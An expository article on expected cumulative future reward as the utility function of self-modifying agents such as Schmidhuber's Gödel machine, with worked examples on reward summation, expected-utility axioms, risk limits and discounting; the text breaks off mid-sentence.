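# Expected Cumulative Future Reward as the Utility Function of a Self-Modifying Agent

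## What does a self-modifying agent try to maximise?

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can change its own code while it runs. A careless change usually breaks a working program, so the agent needs a measure for comparing the program it could become with the program it is now. The best-known candidate is expected cumulative future reward, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from now until the end of its life. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, based a design for self-improving software on this quantity. He took it from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of worked examples.

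### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is a program that acts and receives inputs. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions, such as a room, a market or a chess opponent. At each discrete time step, the agent acts and the environment returns an input. Part of that input is a number, the reward, which measures how good the step was. Rewards can be negative. Schmidhuber mentions a robot that is punished whenever it bumps into an obstacle, and in his formal version the designer writes such rules as axioms. One of his example axioms adds 3 to the running total whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

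Two more terms come from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). A history is the sequence of actions and inputs up to the present. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including those that never occur.

The rule takes the whole history, not just the latest input, because the latest input often leaves out things that matter. In solitaire, the player knows the rules perfectly but cannot see the face-down cards, and has to remember what has already turned up. Solitaire is a partially observable environment, meaning that the agent's inputs do not reveal its full state. An environment can also be unknown, meaning that the agent does not know how it works. Either difficulty can occur without the other. Someone who opens a new computer game, for example, may see the entire map on the screen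 but not know what the buttons do. Both examples come from Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook.

The agents in this theory generally face both at once. Another of Schmidhuber's robots burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots in a world whose reactions it does not know at first. Its reward is proportional to how long it lives, which is at most 100 years, or less if it runs out of petrol or drives off a cliff.

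### Rewriting compared with learning

Every learning program changes as it runs, so an account of self-modification has to distinguish it from ordinary learning. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates those estimates after every reward. A Q-learning agent may behave very differently on its hundredth day than on its first. Everitt and colleagues still count it as following a single policy throughout, because a policy takes the whole history into account. For example, "try both levers for a while, then pull whichever has given more reward" is one policy. The agent uses its changing estimates only to work out what its policy prescribes.

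When an agent modifies itself, it changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action consists of something the agent does to the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that does not modify itself names its current policy again at every step. Computer programs are the natural choice of names, but the model does not require the agent to edit its code in any particular way. A humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer have both modified themselves, because both end up with a different policy.

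Schmidhuber distinguishes self-modifying programs from ordinary learners by which of their parts can change. An ordinary learner has some modifiable parts and a fixed algorithm that modifies them. A self-modifying program can also modify that algorithm, so it can change the way it changes. Q-learning is an ordinary learner by this definition, because its update rule never changes.

The distinction between a self-modifying agent and an ordinary learner is less sharp than it looks. On a deterministic computer, the original software and the stream of inputs together determine everything that happens afterwards, including any rewrites, so one could describe even the most radical self-modifier as following a single policy from the start. The practical difference is that no part of a self-modifier's code is guaranteed to survive, including the part that decides which changes to make. The measure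 it uses to judge improvement therefore matters a great deal. If that measure is slightly wrong, the agent may delete the code that would have corrected the error, whereas a Q-learner would still have its correction rule.

### The formula

Schmidhuber writes the measure as a utility function, that is, a function by which the agent ranks its possible futures:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ), from τ = now to T | s, Env ]

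The term r(τ) is the reward at time step τ, and Σ adds these rewards from the present step to step T, the last step of the agent's life.

The machine's complete internal state, s, is a string of bits that holds the program, the working memory, the latest input (which includes the reward), the latest output and a clock. "Now" is the current reading of that clock. In every cycle, the hardware performs one elementary operation, which turns s into the next state according to a fixed rule.

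Env is the state of the environment. It may depend on what the agent did earlier, and the agent usually sees only part of it. Since u depends on both s and Env, the agent cannot simply look up the value of u. At best it can reason about that value from what s contains and from what its designer told it about the world.

The lifetime T need not be known in advance or fixed. Schmidhuber explicitly allows for actions that lengthen the agent's expected life. For example, if the petrol-burning robot's reward is proportional to its lifetime, finding the next depot raises the sum by adding terms to it.

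The symbol μ stands for a probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each input from the environment, given everything that came before. The agent may not know μ, only that it belongs to a set M of possible distributions, which expresses what the designer knows about the world. M can be as wide as the set of all distributions that a computer could calculate, or so narrow that the environment is completely predictable. The expectation, E_μ, averages the total reward over all the futures that μ permits, weighting each by its probability. If half of the probability lies on futures with a total of 50 and half on futures with a total of 150, the expectation is 100. The vertical bar means "given", so the average covers only futures that start from this machine state and this state of the environment. The notation does not show how an agent should take an average under a distribution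 it does not know, which is a real difficulty that needs separate treatment.

### What the sum leaves out and what it charges for

The sum starts at the current step, so it excludes rewards the agent has already received. Two agents with the same prospects have the same utility, even if one has received far more reward in the past. The past still matters as evidence, because the agent's memories are part of s and affect what it can conclude about the future.

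Computation time affects how much reward the machine can collect, because the machine has a single life with a limited number of cycles and may earn nothing in a cycle it uses for deliberation. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. If it works out the best route to the supermarket in every detail, it goes hungry. It does better to make one crude change to its plans for the evening and leave the details for later. The designer can also penalise computation directly, with axioms that assign a penalty to every hardware instruction and every physical output.

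Expected cumulative future reward is a stricter measure than the one computer scientists often use, because it includes the reward lost during constant delays. Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a very general learning program that Schmidhuber suggests as a possible starting point for a self-modifying agent, begins with a set-up phase in which it examines every proof up to a given length. The usual analysis of running times treats this finite phase as a constant and ignores it, however long it is. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best action is to press a lever repeatedly, with a reward for each press. In that world, an agent still in the set-up phase loses reward at every step, and with suitable axioms there is a short proof that it should stop the phase and start pressing.

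### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its utility. It starts with two programs that share the machine's time. The first, a problem solver, interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, even a poor one. The second, a proof searcher, works through pairs of a candidate program for rewriting the machine and an attempted proof about that candidate. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. Once the searcher proves that switching now has higher utility than carrying on unchanged (a statement Schmidhuber calls the target theorem), the machine hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then overwrite almost everything,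 including the proof searcher, except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input.

The machine might adjust how it divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs. It might change the problem solver to run experiments and learn more about its surroundings. In a world where repeating one action brings the maximum reward, the machine might delete the proof searcher to save time, which Schmidhuber describes as maximising reward "by becoming dumb". Each change counts as an improvement if and only if it raises u by more than continuing the search would.

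Later work has used the design mainly as a point of reference. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate it with the same utility function and observe that developers of self-improving systems now use statistical approximations instead of its proofs.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. It has found a rewrite that takes 10 steps to carry out. It would earn nothing during those steps and 1.2 per step afterwards.

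If the agent keeps the old program, it collects a reward of 100 × 1 = 100. If it switches, it collects nothing for 10 steps and then 90 × 1.2 = 108. The rewrite has the higher utility, so it is an improvement. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it gains by spending 10 of them building faster hardware.

In this example, the agent knows how long it will live, what each program earns and that the rewrite will work, so each choice has only one possible future and its expected reward is simply the reward it will bring. Now suppose the agent does not yet have the rewrite and must stop work for 7 steps to find it. It then has 93 steps left. Switching would bring 83 × 1.2 = 99.6 and carrying on would bring 93, so it should switch. But it would have collected 100 if it had never searched. The 7 lost steps don't affect the decision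 to switch, because the sum counts only future reward, but they do affect the earlier decision to start searching. A search of 6 steps would have been just short enough to be worthwhile, with a total of 84 × 1.2 = 100.8.

### Other measures the design admits

The same utility function can be used for different tasks because the designer chooses what to reward. When the task is to find the shortest round trip through a network within a time limit, Schmidhuber gives a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far. When the task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), the reward is 1/t, where t is the time the machine needs to produce and verify the result.

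The machinery of proof and switching works with any utility function that the designer can state formally. Schmidhuber calls the formula for expected cumulative future reward "typical" and names alternatives, such as worst-case future performance or reward per time interval. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) calls the utility function "user-defined".

Total reward and reward rate are easy to confuse. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber gives the objective as future expected reward within a limited lifetime, but also describes a useful rewrite as one that brings more reward per unit time than before. The rewrite in the example above increases both, raising the average over the 100 remaining steps from 1 to 1.08. The two measures can conflict when a rewrite affects how long the agent lives. A new program that earned 2 per step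 but wore out the hardware after 40 steps would double the rate but cut the total from 100 to 80.

Everitt and colleagues go further and replace the separate reward signal with a utility function that scores each step based on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. A reinforcement learning agent is the special case in which that score equals the last reward it received.

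## Why add up rewards and take the expectation?

A Gödel machine works with any utility function that its designer can state formally, so the choice of expected total reward needs its own justification. Schmidhuber gives practical reasons: an agent with one life has to predict how much reward a program will bring, the formula covers many kinds of problem, and it accounts for the time the agent spends computing. These are good reasons to judge programs by future reward, but weaker reasons to add up the rewards and average the totals. The better arguments for adding and averaging come from decision theory, which studies how to choose consistently under uncertainty.

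### An agent with one life

Many search algorithms find a good program by running candidates and checking their output. Leonid Levin's Universal Search does this for problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the task is to factorise a large number, the search can run a candidate, multiply the factors it returns and discard the candidate if the product is wrong. The failed test takes some time, but the search can then run the next candidate on the same number.

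Nobody can check a program's lifetime reward in this way, because the total is not complete until the life is over. Schmidhuber points out that a naive test of one program would use up the agent's whole life, leaving no time to test another. The agent in the earlier example has 100 steps left and is choosing between its old program and a rewrite. It would need 200 steps to measure what each earns over 100. It also couldn't start the second trial under the same conditions as the first, because it would have burned fuel, moved things around and worn out parts. In a survey of AI's history and prospects, Schmidhuber (2006) notes that most earlier work on reinforcement learning relied on repeatable trials and that his formula doesn't need them.

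Shorter trials are a poor substitute. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that may open one of two boxes on each trial. On trial n, the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds 2ⁿ, but the agent does not know this in advance. The left box is better for the first nine trials, holding 900 francs against 512 on the ninth. On the tenth, the right box holds 1,024 against 1,000, and by the twentieth it holds more than a million against 2,000. An agent that sticks with whatever did best in nine tests will miss almost all of the money. To do better, it has to work out how the contents grow, and switch to the right box before that box has ever held more.

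The Gödel machine makes such predictions by proof. Checking a proof usually takes only a small part of the machine's life, so a proof about a program's future can replace a test that would take too long. But the proof depends on the designer's axioms about the environment. Nine observations do not logically imply that the right box will keep doubling, so the axioms have to supply some reason to expect it.

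The one-life argument also doesn't determine which measure the agent should use. The agent would have to predict its worst-case reward or the size of its last reward, just as it would have to predict its expected total.

### Three tasks in one formula

Schmidhuber's examples show that a designer can express very different tasks as sums of rewards. In the route-finding task, where the reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route at time T, only one term of the sum can be nonzero.

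The Goldbach task also gives a reward only once, but the reward is 1/t, so a proof after 1,000 steps is worth ten times as much as a proof after 10,000. Only the petrol-burning robot accumulates reward over time, and it needs no separate instruction to look for fuel.

These conversions affect how the machine treats risk. Suppose one search method is certain to find a route of length 20, while another finds a route of length 10 or 40 with equal probability. The second method has the longer average route, 25. But if the reward is 1/length, its expected reward is (1/10 + 1/40) / 2 = 0.0625, compared with 0.05 for the first, so a machine that maximises expected reward will choose the second method. If the reward were minus the length, the machine would choose the first. Both rules rank known routes in the same order, but they can lead the machine to make different choices when the route is uncertain.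 A designer who uses an expectation therefore has to get the sizes of the rewards right as well as their order.

In his 2006 survey, Schmidhuber claims that a reward function can encode any formal problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that whether this is true depends on what counts as encoding a problem. If a task is defined as a single desired policy, which fixes one action for each state of the environment, then some reward function always makes that policy optimal. But if a task is instead defined as a ranking of all policies, many tasks have no reward function that reproduces the ranking, at least when each reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prefer the second definition because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

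Their reason applies even more strongly to self-modification. A rewrite nearly always replaces one imperfect program with another, and a reward function that is correct only for the perfect program does not help the agent choose between them.

### Paying for computation

Fixed delays also reduce the sum, although the usual analysis of running times ignores them. That analysis, written in O()-notation, considers only how quickly running time grows with problem size, so an algorithm that needs n steps counts as equal to one that needs a billion times n. Universal Search has the best possible order of growth for its class of problems, but Schmidhuber puts the constant slowdown of such methods at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

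Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH, a general problem solver, has a similar weakness. It is almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a fixed delay that may be enormous. It spends some of its time proving more than the user needs, because it looks for programs that provably work on every possible input even when the user wants the answer for just one. Hutter's AIXI(t,l) may also run up to 2ˡ programs in every cycle after its long set-up phase, where l is the maximum length, in bits, of the programs it considers. If l is 100, that is about 10³⁰ programs before each action.

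An agent with T steps to live gets no reward if the delay is longer than T steps. The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher is optimal only in the O() sense, so the machine may have good reason to replace it with a faster one.

Delays count against the agent more because its lifetime is finite than because rewards are added up. A measure based on the worst-case total over the same lifetime would count the same delays. The effect of computation time also depends on the reward the designer chooses. In the route task, computation before the deadline does not in itself lower the reward, whereas in the Goldbach task every extra step does.

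### Why take the expectation?

The expectation is easy to justify to a gambler who plays thousands of rounds, because the average winnings per round will settle close to it. An agent with one life receives only the rewards of the one future it lives through, so it needs a justification for the expectation that doesn't depend on the long run.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, then one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these axioms to an agent's possible histories. Each option is a probability distribution over finite histories, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another.

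The first axiom, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from having no view. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared.

Transitivity rules out preferences that go in a circle. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C. Groups can easily break this rule even when none of their members does. If three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles matter when developers learn a reward function from people's comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that no single reward can fit one. The three differences in reward around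 the cycle add up to zero, but all three would have to be positive to match the preferences.

The third axiom is independence, which Bowling and colleagues explain with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because both coins give chocolate on tails. Independence was the axiom that made early readers sceptical of the whole theory.

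Continuity requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some weighted coin flip between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a guaranteed banana. The axiom therefore rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest risk of them for an ordinary gain.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation matches the agent's preferences. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that it and the other rewards produce together.

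The theorem thus justifies averaging utilities, but not averaging whatever quantity the designer uses as a reward. Skalse and Abate note that it may be natural to prefer a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has an expected value of 5.5. An agent can have this preference and still satisfy all four axioms. For example, if its utility is the square root of total reward, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66, so the agent maximises expected utility by choosing the option with the lower expected total reward.

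### Why add the rewards up?

The four axioms assign a number to a whole history, while a reward belongs to a single step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly when this "reward hypothesis" is true.

If the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, the answer is simple. Let h be the history so far and x the next step. The reward for x can then be the change in utility that it brings:

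r(x; h) = u(h followed by x) − u(h)

Suppose the utility of a history starts at 0 and becomes 3, then 2, then 7 as the agent takes three steps. Each reward is the change in utility at that step, so the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7, the utility of the whole history. The same calculation works for any utility function, so the sum needs no assumption beyond the four axioms. But calculating these rewards may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or designer may not have.

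Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing the same step x in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the futures. A value below 1 gives less weight to what comes later. Schmidhuber's plain sum has γ = 1 at every step, so it requires the strictest form of the axiom, in which delay makes no difference.

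For example, suppose future A is worth 100, future B is worth 60 and step x has a reward of 5. An even chance of "x, then A" or "B" is worth (105 + 60) / 2 = 82.5. An even chance of "x, then B" or "A" is worth (65 + 100) / 2, which is also 82.5. The agent goes through x with the same probability in both cases, and it is indifferent to whether x delays the good future or the mediocre one.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a function γ such that

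u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h)

Here h is the future that follows x. With γ = 1, applying the equation step by step gives Schmidhuber's sum. The paper that proves the theorem also provides an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from the preferences. The theorem turns a vague disagreement about whether rewards are enough into five axioms that one can check against particular goals. It doesn't show that every sensible goal satisfies them.

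If γ can take any value from zero upwards, the fifth axiom amounts to requiring that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which one the agent prefers. This requirement is easier to test than the original axiom.

### "Do it exactly once"

Some ordinary goals fail that test. Suppose an agent has two steps and should press a button exactly once. At the second step, it should wait if it has already pressed and press if it hasn't, so the ranking of the two actions depends on what it did first. No Markov reward can express this goal. If a press earns p and a wait earns w, two presses earn 2p, one press earns p + w, and no presses earn 2w. The total for one press is the average of the other two totals, so it cannot exceed both.

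*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a Markov reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat a single action are optimal too. Markov rewards fail in a similar way to express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the agent may choose any direction. To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew sets of 200 random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks. Random tasks may not resemble the goals people have, but the result suggests that the failures are not limited to a few contrived cases.

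The usual reply is to let the reward depend on history. For the button, counting presses is enough. The first press earns 1 and the second earns −1, so exactly one press gives the highest total. Abel and colleagues leave out history-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With ten possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20, too many for an agent to learn a separate reward for each. A counter avoids this problem because it records only the number of presses, which is the only part of the history that matters here.

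This reply works well for Schmidhuber's formula, which doesn't require Markov rewards. A Gödel machine receives its reward with its other inputs, and the device that issues the reward can keep a counter. The "exactly once" objection applies to rewards that ignore the past, not to adding up rewards.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This is a difficulty for a designer who must choose the rewards before knowing which environment the agent will face. Bowling and colleagues avoid it in their theorem by defining goals over histories, without reference to any environment, but the designer must then have preferences among histories that may never be possible.

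Even with a memory of the past, rewards can't always express goals about what could have happened. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". If an agent never went back, a record of its actions may not be enough to tell whether it could have. Bowling and colleagues require an agent to be indifferent between two policies that produce the same histories. By their standard, a self-modification that gives the agent a way back is an improvement only if there is some chance that the agent will use it.

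### Risk limits and competing goals

A limit on risk is a problem for taking the expectation as well as for adding up rewards. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected reward from a program with at most a 5% chance of earning nothing. The old program always earns 100. A new one has a 90% chance of earning 200 and a 10% chance of earning nothing. The new program breaks the limit, so the agent keeps the old one, even though the new one's expected reward is 180.

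Now suppose the agent must choose before a fair coin is tossed. On heads it gets 100 whichever program it chose, and on tails the chosen program runs. The new program's overall chance of earning nothing is now only 5%, and its expected reward is 140 against 100, so the agent chooses it. Adding an outcome common to both options has reversed the agent's preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in constrained decision problems, where an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a minimum. Continuity fails there too, since adding even a tiny chance of an unacceptable option can push a mixture below the minimum.

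Limits on risk are a common and reasonable safety measure, but they create a particular problem for a self-modifying agent. If the coin lands on tails, the agent will want its old program back. An agent that foresees this has a motive to rewrite itself before the toss so that it can't change its mind. Preferences that satisfy independence don't create that motive. This seems to me a practical advantage in a machine that can edit its own code, more than a general proof that such preferences are rational.

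Competing goals raise a different difficulty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards also does. The designer then needs an exchange rate, such as how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in crash risk. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot put safety first and use punctuality only to break ties. It also cannot rank policies by their performance on whichever goal they serve worst, or by how many goals reach an acceptable level.

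A strict priority for safety violates continuity, because no gain in punctuality can make up for any loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such ordered goals. Designers need it only if they mean the priority literally. A taxi that accepted no extra risk for any gain in punctuality would probably never drive.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises another challenge, from biology. It concedes that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them into one number. But it argues that some drives act as minimum requirements, for which independence fails. Independence does fail if the requirement is a cap on the probability of dying of thirst, but a large penalty for dying of thirst satisfies it, because the penalty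 applies to an outcome. The paper also cites experiments in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in changing environments than agents with a single reward. Those results suggest that dividing up a goal can help an agent learn, but a single number could still express the goal.

The sum is popular partly because it is easy to calculate with. The total from now on equals the present reward plus the total from the next step on, and standard algorithms use this relation to work backwards from later rewards to earlier decisions. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers have arguably chosen their assumptions to keep such calculations easy. Other ways of combining rewards can also be calculated step by step. For instance, the lowest reward from now on is the smaller of the present reward and the lowest reward from the next step on. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends the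 standard equations to a wide class of these rules but takes no position on the reward hypothesis.

### Average or worst case?

Schmidhuber allows a designer to replace the expectation with worst-case performance, which can change whether the agent accepts a rewrite. In the running example, the rewrite brings 108 and the old program 100. Suppose the rewrite now has a 5% chance of failing and earning nothing. Its expected value is 0.95 × 108 = 102.6, so an agent that maximises the expectation still accepts it. An agent that maximises the worst case keeps the old program, because the rewrite could earn 0.

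An agent that maximises expected reward accepts the rewrite as long as the chance of failure is below about 7.4%. If it maximises worst-case reward instead, it rejects the rewrite at any chance of failure above zero, even one in a million, which violates the continuity axiom.

Judging a rewrite by its worst case, however, requires only a list of possible outcomes, which is an advantage when their probabilities are doubtful. If the true chance of failure were 10% instead of 5%, the rewrite would be worth 97.2 on average, and accepting it would be a mistake. The mistake could also be permanent, since an agent that earns nothing for the rest of its life has no opportunity to learn from it. The risk grows with each rewrite. An agent that accepts ten, each with an independent 5% chance of ending its income, has only about a 60% chance of getting through them all.

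But the worst case becomes useless for comparing the programs once the old one can fail too. If there is even a remote possibility that the hardware breaks down immediately, both programs have a worst case of 0, so neither ranks higher. A Gödel machine that has to prove a strict gain would then never accept a rewrite, even one that doubled its reward in every other future. This becomes more likely as the designer's axioms allow more possibilities.

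A designer who considers a 5% risk too high can instead use a utility that grows more slowly than reward. If utility is the square root of total reward, the old program has an expected utility of 10 and the rewrite 0.95 × √108, or about 9.87, so the agent declines. It would accept if the chance of failure were below about 3.8%. This utility satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but it is no longer a plain sum, and past rewards begin to affect the agent's choices. If the square root applies to lifetime reward, an agent that has already collected 10,000 will accept the same rewrite that a new agent with the same prospects declines.

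## Over what stretch of future should rewards be counted?

The totals in the running example are finite because the agent has 100 steps left. If it could run forever, the old program's total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, would grow without limit, and so would the rewrite's, despite the ten steps without reward. A Gödel machine could not prove the target theorem for this rewrite, because neither infinite total is greater than the other. It could not prove the theorem for a program that earned a million per step either.

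Comparing running totals sometimes shows which program is better. After n steps, the rewrite leads by 0.2n − 12, so it stays ahead from step 61 onwards. But if one program repeatedly earns 1, 0, 0, 1 and another repeatedly earns 0, 1, 1, 0, the lead keeps alternating between them, and the comparison ranks neither above the other.

An agent that lives forever can also keep putting off earning any reward. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sums this up as "immortal agents are lazy" and describes an agent that earns nothing until it takes a certain action. Taking the action at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. An agent that knows its last step should wait until then to act, but one with no last step can always get more by waiting longer, so it never acts and earns nothing.

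### A finite lifetime

Schmidhuber's formula avoids infinite totals by counting rewards only up to T, the last step of the agent's life. If n steps remain, the old program yields a total reward of n and the rewrite yields 1.2 × (n − 10), so the rewrite is an improvement if more than 60 steps remain and a mistake if fewer do.

The same calculation applies to the machine that spends 10 of its 100 years building faster hardware. Suppose it receives no reward while building and afterwards receives f times as much per year as before. Building increases its total reward if 90f is greater than 100, so the new hardware must raise its yearly reward by more than 11%. A machine with 50 years left needs a gain of more than 25%, and one with 20 years left has to more than double its yearly reward. A machine with ten years or less left can't gain by building, because it would have no time to use the hardware.

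Now suppose the machine can repeat the project, gaining 20% each time. It should build for the first four decades, since more than 60 years remain at the start of each, and then work for the last 60 years. It would earn 60 × 1.2⁴, or about 124 times its original yearly income, compared with 100 if it never built anything. A fifth project would exactly break even.

T may also be uncertain, in which case the expectation averages over possible lifetimes. If the agent in the running example is equally likely to have 20 or 100 steps left, the rewrite loses 8 in the first case and gains 8 in the second, so it breaks even on average, just as it would with 60 steps for certain. If the two equally likely lifetimes are 5 and 115 steps, the average is still 60, but the rewrite loses 5 or gains 11, so it is worth making. The loss is only 5 because an agent that stops halfway through the ten-step pause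 misses only five steps of reward.

Hutter objects to a fixed lifetime because, in practice, designers often don't know how long a system will run. People decide that partly by watching how well it performs. He also objects that the plain sum gives no extra credit for earning rewards early.

### Discounting

The usual remedy for an endless life is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ for each step of delay:

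u = E_μ[ Σ γ^(τ − now) r(τ), from τ = now to ∞ | s, Env ]

A constant reward of 1 per step is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 if γ is 0.95 and 100 if γ is 0.99. In the running example, the rewrite multiplies income by 1.2 but delays it by ten steps, so it is better than the old program if 1.2 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.982. The rewrite is worth 108.5 against the old program's 100 if γ is 0.99, and 14.4 against 20 if γ is 0.95.

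Discounting sets no last step, but it does give an effective horizon, which Hutter defines as the number of steps after which only half of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or about 38 steps at the break-even value of γ = 0.982 and about 14 at γ = 0.95. Hutter objects that for every such horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A discounting agent can also settle permanently on the worse of two levers, because finding out which is better means giving up reward now for a benefit that mostly comes later.

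*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of the discount factor γ in a small simulated world. At any step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that paid 1,000 after six steps without reward. The agent knew the rules and planned ahead by sampling possible futures. Over 200 steps, it earned 792 when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two options, probably because the sampling was too imprecise to separate options of similar value. The result follows from the theory, but it shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on a parameter that the designer may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

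One justification for discounting is that the agent might die. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that γ can be the probability of surviving each step. The break-even value of 0.982 then means a 1.8% risk of death per step, or an average life of about 55 steps. That is slightly less than the 60 steps the agent needs if it knows its lifetime, because an early death limits how much reward it can lose by rewriting itself.

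Discounting gives a finite value only if rewards don't grow too quickly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a machine can always raise its future rewards by another 20% by pausing for ten steps to upgrade. Each upgrade would multiply its discounted value by about 1.085, so there would be no best time to stop upgrading and start collecting rewards. Both Hutter's analysis and his later one with Lattimore rule this out by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

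Other schemes let the horizon grow. Hutter favours quadratic discounting, which gives the reward at step k of the agent's life a weight of about 1/k². With the similar weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and the effective horizon is k steps. The agent therefore plans about as far ahead as it has lived, which Hutter compares to the way people plan their lives.

Under this scheme, an agent's age determines whether it should accept a rewrite. At step k, the old program is worth 1/k and the rewrite in the running example is worth 1.2/(k + 10), so making the rewrite immediately beats never making it once k exceeds 50. But the agent does even better by waiting until step 105, because the loss from the ten-step pause shrinks as its horizon grows.

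Lattimore and Hutter also discuss an alternative in which the agent does not discount and the environment's rewards shrink over time instead. This keeps the sum finite, but only in environments whose rewards do shrink, and the designer can no longer set the agent's patience separately.

### Plans that the agent will not keep

Some ways of weighting the future make an agent change its mind without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter call a discounting scheme time-consistent if the plan that looks best now will still look best when the time comes to carry it out. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. After 30 days, they would therefore abandon their plan to wait for the $110.

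Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means less patience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) has an example with κ = 1 that resembles joining a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the result, and 0 for going home. If these steps follow one another, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home, so the agent goes home with a total reward of −1.

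An agent that foresaw this would not buy, and would get 0 instead of −1. If it can rewrite itself before buying, it can do better by changing its discounting so that, at the second step, it still gives exercise and enjoyment the relative weights it gives them now. It will then carry out the plan, which is worth 1 by its present measure, so it should make the change if doing so reduces its reward by less than 1. Adding only an instruction to exercise might not be enough, because the later agent's preferences would still give it a reason to delete the instruction.

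Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which schemes are time-consistent. Suppose an agent at step k gives weight d(k, t) to the reward at step t. The scheme is consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a number α(k) such that

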